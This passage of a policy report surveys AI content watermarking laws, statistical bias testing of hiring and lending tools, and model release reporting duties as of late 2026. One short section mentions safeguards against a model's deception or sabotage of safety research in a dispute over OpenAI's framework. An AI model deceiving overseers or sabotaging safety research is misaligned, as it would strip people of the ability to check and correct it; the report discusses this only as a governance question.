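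A 1% error rate would be respectable for forensic detection but is far too high for a watermark. With the same 90% catch rate, the 40-of-48 watermark would produce an average of about 0.16 false flags among the 99,000 genuine images in the second case, so more than 99.9% of its flags would be correct. This accuracy is the main argument for marking content when it is made instead of recognising it later.

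Failing to find a mark is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose again that 5% of 100,000 images are AI-made, and that the detector reads only the watermark of one company, which made a fifth of them. It finds 900 of that company's 1,000 images. Of the 99,100 images left, 4,100 are AI-made, so a negative result lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 5% to 4.1%.

Checking more companies' detectors would help, but some AI-generated content will always lack a mark. It may come from an older system, be too short, or have been rewritten. Anthropic lists six older Claude models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark under some settings. A detection tool can therefore report "we found none of our marks", but it should never report "human-made".

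Marks can also end up on content they don't belong to. The marking code requires companies to assess whether someone could copy or alter a mark to misrepresent where content came from. A false AI mark on a genuine photograph could help a politician dismiss real evidence, which may be worse than a missing mark on a fake.

### Whether companies mark and platforms tell anyone

Three audits from 2025 give a baseline from before the EU and California duties applied. They measure different links in the chain.

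*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible labelling of deepfakes in 18%. With only 50 systems, the first figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but even the top of that range is only about half. The study counted each system equally, however many images it produced, so these figures don't measure the share of all AI images that had marks.

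The other two audits looked at platforms. Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled about 30% of them. *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it put the notice in the video's description. A single video is a tiny sample, but the test isolates the platforms' failure well because Sora had already supplied the credentials.

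If 38% of generators mark their output and platforms label 30% of what people post, a regulator that checks only the generators could see full compliance while viewers still see few labels. An audit should follow the same files from the generator to what a viewer sees and count the losses at each stage.

Companies must separately test whether marks survive ordinary editing. The marking code lists the operations to cover, including recompression, cropping, changing the file format, printing and scanning, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. Companies must measure accuracy after these operations with the same metrics they use for untouched content, on samples of varied length, size and subject. But the code sets no maximum error rate. Companies may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They have to give their documentation to a regulator only on a reasoned request.

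Two companies could both claim that 95% of their watermarks survive, even if one tested light compression and the other tested a photograph of a screen. A useful report would give a separate survival rate for each operation and each type of content, along with the false-match rate at the same detection threshold. It should also cover files uploaded to and then downloaded from the largest social platforms, since nearly every viral picture goes through that processing. Testing a thousand marked files per operation would measure a survival rate of around 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

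### The laws that apply in December 2026

In the EU, the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text. The Council of the EU's final text of the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December to comply. That text entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The transition period has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

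Exceptions cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, and certain uses in criminal investigations. The first exception will cause arguments because much commercial use falls between fixing commas, which is clearly exempt, and rewriting every paragraph, which clearly isn't.

Article 50(4) separately requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them. Under the marking code, the disclosure should be a visible "AI" icon or an equivalent label, for instance in the top right corner. In a video, the label has to appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. Audio-only deepfakes need a short spoken disclaimer at the start. Published AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.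 The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a private individual who posts a deepfake for fun has no duty to label it under this article.

Signing the marking code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince regulators some other way that its measures are adequate. The European Commission's list of 18 November names 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on providers. Only six of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments have signed that section: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral has also signed it. Adobe and Stability AI, which both make image generators, have not, and neither has xAI.

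California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) describes this as the first phase of a coordinated effort with the EU. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 amended the Act on 30 September, with immediate effect. The bill removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use.

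The Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives their name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking it. The earlier version also required providers to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, to the extent technically feasible. As with "robust", inspectors have no agreed test for whether a disclosure meets this standard.

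The licensing rules are far more exact. If a provider knows that a customer has modified a licensed system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the customer. The customer then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If the customer doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. But the provider has no duty to look for such changes, so it may never learn of them, and the 72-hour deadline may never start.

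China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require a visible or audible label on content that might mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and the item. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers that content is AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, or suspected to be AI-generated if the platform finds other traces. These three levels are a sensible way to present uncertain evidence, though the third relies on the type of forensic detection that produces the most false alarms.

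| | White House commitment | EU AI Act and marking code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies in December 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, to old and new systems | Yes, as amended in September | Yes |
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Metadata, watermark or both | Both, with exceptions | Hard-to-remove disclosure | Metadata; watermark optional |
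| Visible label | No | Deepfakes and some published text, by professional users | No | Content that might mislead |
| Detection tool | Yes, users unspecified | Free; text detector may be limited to experts | Free | None for the public |
| Platforms | No | Encouraged to preserve metadata | Separate duties | Must check and label |

The table's last row probably matters most for what people see. California extended its Act to large platforms and camera makers in 2025, but under that amendment the platform duties begin in January 2027 and the camera duties a year later. The EU's marking code only encourages platforms to keep the metadata. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, expects providers will have to work with platforms to display the marks. He also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated, which gives platforms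 a commercial reason to delay displaying the marks.

Companies that make AI generators also have an incentive not to mark their output, because a company that marks alone risks losing users to competitors that don't. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI abandoned a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after a survey in which almost 30% of users said they would use it less if it did. A binding rule removes much of that risk, which may explain why OpenAI has now signed a code that requires text watermarks.

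### The detection tool

The EU's marking code specifies who may use the detector, which the White House left open. The general public must be able to check, free of charge, any content it may see. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. All companies must delete an uploaded file straight after checking it. On request, they must provide a signed result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check, so that a newspaper or court can later confirm which file the tool checked and what it reported.

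The marking code also requires a replacement detector to recognise content that the old one could, and a company that closes down to hand its own detector to the authorities. Otherwise, millions of marked files could suddenly become impossible to check.

While detectors for plain text remain unreliable, companies may limit them to verified experts. As of December 2026, Anthropic lets anyone check a file's Content Credentials with a free tool, but its text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some business customers. The restriction protects people from careless accusations, but it also prevents most readers of a watermarked text from finding out that it has a watermark.

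For now, someone checking a suspicious picture that has no credential has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories of the marking code have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can adopt a shared way to route queries to the right detector, put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, or run a joint detector. Any of these would let one query cover many companies, making a negative result more informative. If the detectors in the earlier example covered four-fifths of AI images instead of one-fifth, a negative result would cut the chance that a picture is AI-made from 5% to about 1.5%.

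## Testing AI systems for discrimination

Discrimination rarely shows in one decision, whereas one picture is enough to check whether an image generator marks its output. A rejected applicant can't tell whether a hiring tool would have passed someone of another sex with the same record, and the employer can't tell either until it compares many applicants. The White House commitments require no particular test for discrimination, leaving the method to each company. A company could arguably keep its promise to discuss "effects on fairness and bias" in public reports by including a paragraph admitting that its model may reflect social biases.

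A duty that an outsider can check must require someone to name the decision to be tested and the groups to be compared, obtain data on who belongs to which group, choose a measure and a threshold, run the test, correct any problems found, and test again once the system is in use. The choices at each step can change the result.

### The decision, the groups and the data

Testing a model for bias requires naming a specific decision, such as whether an applicant gets an interview. If two employers use the same software, but one rejects everyone who scores below 60 and the other interviews the top 20 applicants, the gap in interview rates between groups may be much larger at one employer than at the other.

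Discrimination law usually determines which groups a test compares. New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. Every result below the usual threshold came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

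Finding out who belongs to which group can be legally difficult. American employers commonly ask applicants to state their sex and race voluntarily, and many decline. Except for mortgages, federal credit regulations mostly forbid lenders to ask about race, so a lender that wants to test its model often estimates race from surnames and addresses, and misclassifies some people. In the EU, data on ethnicity and health are specially protected, but the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards that include deleting it afterwards.

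### The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

The most common measure is the selection-rate ratio, which Local Law 144 calls the impact ratio. It is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Under the US four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is high.

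The ratio also ignores how many people the tester compared. To check whether chance could explain a gap, a tester can calculate:

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *r* is the selection rate for both groups together. If both groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The formula is too rough for very small groups, so the second row of the table uses an exact calculation.

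| Selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Chance of a gap this large if prospects were equal | Plausible range for the true ratio (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 against 42 of 100 | 0.70 | Fails | Under 2% | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 6 of 10 against 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | About 66% | 0.27 to 1.66 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 against 5,800 of 10,000 | 0.97 | Passes | About 0.4% | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The second case has the worst ratio but the weakest evidence. With ten people selected out of twenty, random shuffling would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time, since only an even split of five and five would give a smaller one. The third case passes comfortably, yet the gap is almost certainly real, and the second group loses 200 places because of it. The gap in the first case is probably not due to chance alone, although the true ratio could still be above 0.8.

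A duty should therefore require companies to report the ratio, the number of applicants in each group, and the range. If the favoured group's selection rate is 60%, a tester needs about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.8. Many employers won't have that many applicants for one job.

The ratio of two groups' success rates is least informative when nearly everyone succeeds. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.98, but members of the second group are twice as likely to be refused. Testers should compare refusal rates as well as approval rates.

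Missing data can matter more than the threshold. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the applicants whose group nobody recorded could move a result. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate lies somewhere between:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, the reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.96. But if another 40 applicants didn't state their sex and all were women, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 34% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.69 to 1.26. Under the same extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues instead divided the missing applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones.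 Unlike a stricter threshold, better data collection would narrow the range of possible ratios.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates leave out whether the tool was right. An employer may care more about how many of the people it selects turn out to do the job well, and a capable applicant cares about the risk of a wrongful rejection. Each concern has its own measure:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well.
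- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who would do it well.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of capable applicants the tool rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of incapable applicants the tool selects.

These numbers are tied together. In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* are capable, and the tool selects (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. For every capable person selected, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV incapable ones. Dividing the number of incapable people it selects by the (1 − *p*)*N* incapable people in the group gives:

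FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool has the same positive predictive value (0.8) and false negative rate (0.2) for two groups, but their base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. Then the false positive rate is 20% for the first group (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and about 9% for the second (0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8).

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the tool selects 500 people from the first group, 400 of them capable, and 300 from the second, 240 of them capable. An incapable applicant in the first group is more than twice as likely to be selected as one in the second. The selection-rate ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, well below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, even though capable applicants face the same risk of rejection in both groups.

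Equalising selection rates would make selections from the second group less accurate than those from the first. To select 500 people from the second group, the employer would have to take at least 200 who can't do the job well, because only 300 can. At most 60% of the people selected from that group would then be able to do the job well, against 80% from the first. Better engineering can reduce these errors, but as long as base rates differ and the tool makes some false selections, it can't equalise positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate all at once.

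The meaning of "positive" depends on what the model predicts. In a model that predicts loan defaults, a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the lender refuses, so a high false positive rate harms the group it applies to.

The base rate is open to dispute. Employers usually estimate it from performance reviews or promotions, which may reflect a manager's prejudice and cover only the people they hired. If a company has long rejected capable women, its records won't show how well they would have done. Distrust of the records is a good reason to prefer selection rates, which don't depend on them, but anyone who trusts the records will think equal selection rates ignore real differences in ability. The drafter must choose the measure, because a tester free to choose could calculate them all and report the one that looks best.

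### Correcting a gap and testing again

When a test shows a gap, the company should look for the feature that causes it. Suppose a tool deducts points for breaks in employment, and women have more of them. If breaks don't predict performance, removing that feature helps women without making the tool less accurate. If breaks are somewhat predictive, the company can look for another model that is about as accurate and produces a smaller gap.

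Since 1991, US federal law has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A company may therefore redesign a test for everyone to reduce a disparity, but may not set a lower passing score for the disadvantaged group.

The company should test any correction on applicants whose data it didn't use to design it, because the correction may work only on the original data. It then needs to retest while the system is in use, because applicants change and vendors update their software. If it tests only once a year, in January, it can miss a February update until the following January. Colorado's new law, discussed below, requires developers to tell their customers about material updates, and a drafter could require a retest after those same updates.

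### How New York City's hiring-audit law has worked

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best evidence of what happens when a government requires this kind of testing. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can still comply.

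It also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process.

To measure what an applicant could find, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, most of which hire Cornell graduates. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer in October and November 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

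That 5% can't be read as a compliance rate, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Companies choose which audit results to post, so the published ratios may look better than the full set. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors reported that some clients paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Companies have a financial motive to withhold poor results, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

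Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger, later collection of audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is broadly compatible with the earlier finding, because the earlier sample averaged about 30 ratios per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. Judging audits by whether any ratio is below 0.8 therefore penalises auditors who examine more groups.

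The audits also varied in quality. The rules let an auditor use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit measured nothing about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute such problems to rules that let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

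For tools that give scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The share of the lower-scoring group above the median is 0.85 times that of the other group, which passes. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the ratio is 0.70.

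The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted a fifth of the ratios in the first study for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. In a pool of 20,000 applicants, a group of 300 is large enough to test but can be left out because it is under 2%, while a group of nine in a pool of 300 is 3% and can't be left out under this rule.

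Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 line, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

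DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement anyway, though their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit. Changes at DCWP may also lead to it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff and a new data-analysis division. He has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities.

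A drafter could remove much of the null-compliance problem by making employers that use no covered tool say so. The numbers here are illustrative:

Every employer with more than 100 staff in the city must file a yearly statement listing each automated tool it uses to screen, score or rank applicants, or stating that it uses none. For each tool, an independent auditor must report selection rates and ratios at the cut-off the employer uses, with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. If a ratio is below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance, the employer must find the cause, record what it changed and retest within 90 days. The regulator must publish every audit and keep earlier ones available.

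The last sentence follows a recommendation by Gerchick and colleagues, who saw employers overwrite old audits with new ones at the same web address. The clause doesn't remove the employer's fear of lawsuits. Legal protection for honest publication would encourage disclosure, but it would also deprive applicants with real grievances of evidence.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

A general-purpose language model is harder to test for discrimination than a hiring tool, which has a known purpose and leaves a record of whom it selected. The same model may rank CVs for one customer, draft rejection letters for another and advise a third on loans. The developer doesn't see whom its customers hire, and they don't know how it trained the model. Much of the output is free text, so someone must first decide what counts as an unfavourable answer.

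Researchers usually use paired tests to make up for the lack of records. They give a model the same application twice, change only the name or the stated race, and compare the answers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this with three models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

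*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen et al., 2024) tested models on real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Models from three leading firms recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to use no bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

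Anti-bias instructions looked less dependable a year later. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Despite anti-bias instructions, the models this time favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Adjusting the models' internal representations of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

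Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The reversal is more useful because it shows that the direction of a model's bias can depend on the task and the wording around it. A developer's claim that its model "shows no racial bias" therefore holds at most for the prompts it tried. Running the same ten CVs a thousand times adds little because, as with repeated safety tests, the trials aren't independent.

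It makes sense to split the duty between the developer and whoever uses the model to make decisions about people. The developer can run paired tests on a few common uses, publish the prompts and repeat the tests with each new version. The user has to test its own decisions, with its own instructions and applicants. Colorado's new law divides responsibility similarly. It excludes a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for important decisions about people, provided its use policy forbids such decisions. An employer that pastes CVs into such a chatbot to decide whom to reject arguably loses that exclusion, because it intends to use the chatbot for an important decision about people.

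### The law in December 2026

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a law that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The earlier law never took effect, and a federal court had temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. It keeps duties on disclosure and records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

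The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people before it uses automated technology to materially influence a decision about, for example, their job, home, loan or health care. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not default to the system's output. An inspector could check for defaulting by counting reversals, since a reviewer who upholds all of 500 decisions may be relying on the system's output. None of these duties requires the company to compare selection rates between groups.

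The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the thresholds in the two as very different. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in October and said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Enforcement may start late in any case, as LawFuel reported in June that the court's stay also covers the new law, until 14 days after a ruling on a motion that xAI will file once the rules are final.

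The EU AI Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems will apply to hiring and credit-scoring tools from December 2027. Providers will have to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them, but the Act sets no ratio for them to meet. European equality law already applies to employers that discriminate with software.

US federal policy has moved away from measuring outcomes. Lawyers use "disparate impact" for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, and "disparate treatment" for treating someone differently because of their group. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give it low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by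 the end of September. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and the Civil Rights Act has expressly recognised disparate-impact claims in employment since 1991, so applicants can still sue without the agency's help.

A second order, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerned ideological bias. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. It applies only to federal purchases. The December 2025 order against state AI laws connected this concern to discrimination law. It singled out Colorado's statute, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes, and argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid a disparate impact.

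### Which wrong to measure

These policies reflect a disagreement about what bias is. A hiring tool might give identical CVs the same score whatever the name, but deduct points for employment gaps and so select fewer women. A paired test would not flag this tool, but a selection-rate ratio might.

People who want to measure outcomes argue that intent is almost impossible to find in software with billions of learned numbers, and that a rejected applicant loses the job whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. A rule that never mentions a group can also exclude it for no good reason. In American employment law, the ratio is only the first step in a case. The employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the applicant can answer that a less harmful alternative would have worked as well.

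The opposing view is that unequal results have many causes, such as schooling or who chose to apply, that an employer didn't create and can't control. Defending every disparity in court is expensive, so companies may quietly aim for equal numbers, which means treating individuals according to their group. Executive Order 14281 makes this argument. It has some merit, because fairness measures conflict and equal selection rates can require unequal accuracy. But a test that checks only for unequal treatment would clear the tool that penalises employment breaks even if those breaks predicted nothing, and an employer seems to gain little from keeping such a feature. The two sides disagree most when the feature does predict performance, and statistics can't settle how much accuracy an employer should give up for a smaller gap between groups.

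Political slant differs from discrimination because it concerns what a model tells people rather than how it ranks them. Supporters of a neutrality duty argue that a model with hundreds of millions of users could shift public opinion without anyone noticing, and that taxpayers shouldn't fund one that distorts facts to suit a cause. Critics reply that there is no agreed standard of neutrality, and that a government assessing it will tend to judge in its own favour.

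Testers can pair questions here too, for instance by asking for a critical essay about a politician from each party and comparing refusals, length and tone. But truthful essays may not be equally critical. If one politician has a fraud conviction, a truthful model will write a harsher essay about that one, and a test that measures only tone will record that as bias. The federal order requires both truthfulness and neutrality, so its testers would have to choose pairs with comparable facts and show outsiders how they chose them.

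## Reporting test results, flaws and incidents

Few people see a company test its model, so most of what the public knows about the tests comes from the company's reports. When a company releases a model, it may have to publish a short summary and give a regulator a much longer document. After release, outside researchers find flaws that the tests missed, and some flaws lead to incidents that the company must report within days.

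### Reports at release

The sixth White House commitment calls for a public report on each significant new model that covers its safety tests and red-teaming results. Companies usually publish this report as a "system card" or "model card". The commitment sets no deadline, so a company that publishes two months after launch hasn't clearly broken its promise.

Under the EU Code, a company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues require a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Among other things, the company must also provide:

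- a description of each version and how its risks and safeguards differ;
- the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt;
- all test results that matter for systemic risk, and how the company ran and scored the tests;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there was no outside test;
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The conditions are probably the most useful part for an inspector. Suppose a company writes that the biological risk is acceptable as long as its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If a researcher then shows that the filter blocks only 80%, the company has to update its report.

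A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with the justification and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing about the model has changed. The AI Office gets everything except what national security laws require the company to remove. That exception could matter for American companies, because the US government's cyber benchmark is classified.

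The public may get much less. A company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but must keep high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. So if an outsider finds no summary, they can't tell from this whether the company has broken the Code.

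The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish almost identical reports by the day they deploy a model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions, most of which an ordinary product page would include. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

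Developers may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU Code has no similar rule for its public summaries.

Neither state requires a transparency report on a model that only the developer's own staff use, however capable it is. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

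### What a useful test report contains

A reader who wants to judge a test needs to know which version of the model the company tested, how, on what sample, with what result and how much uncertainty, who ran the test, and what the company did about it. An invented entry shows how little space this takes:

> We tested whether the launch version, with its normal safeguards, would help someone break into computer networks. An outside team made 300 attempts, five in each of 60 scenarios, and two succeeded (0.7%). If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. We blocked the method behind both successes. The same team then made 300 attempts in 60 new scenarios, and none succeeded.

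The statement "Our tests found no significant increase in risk" might describe the same results, but nobody could check it. The table compares the legal requirements with this list.

| What a reader needs | EU Model Report, for the AI Office | Public report by a large developer in California or New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Each version and how it differs | Release date |
| Method | How the company ran and scored each test | Summary of the risk assessment |
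| Sample | The tasks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test | Not required |
| Result | All results relevant to systemic risk | Summary |
| Uncertainty | Assumptions about use, and the safety margin | Not required |
| Who tested | Access and resources of inside and outside testers | Extent of outside involvement |
| What followed | Safeguards, and how the company decided to proceed | Other steps under its framework |

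Neither the Code nor the state laws expressly require companies to report a range of plausible values around a test result. The Code gives statistical significance only as one example of how a company can show that its tests are rigorous.

Companies' public documents have similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies run many kinds of tests on their flagship models but often reveal little about their methods and too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test models before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

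A company's response to a test result can be the hardest item to check, as the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed. OpenAI's framework required models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that the model had reached this risk level but OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards before release. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

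A reader of the safety report couldn't tell whether OpenAI had always interpreted its framework that way. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An ambiguous framework therefore makes a violation harder to prove. Companies should decide what a threshold requires before they know which models will reach it.

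### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index is the broadest regular measure of what companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering training data, computing power, testing, and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

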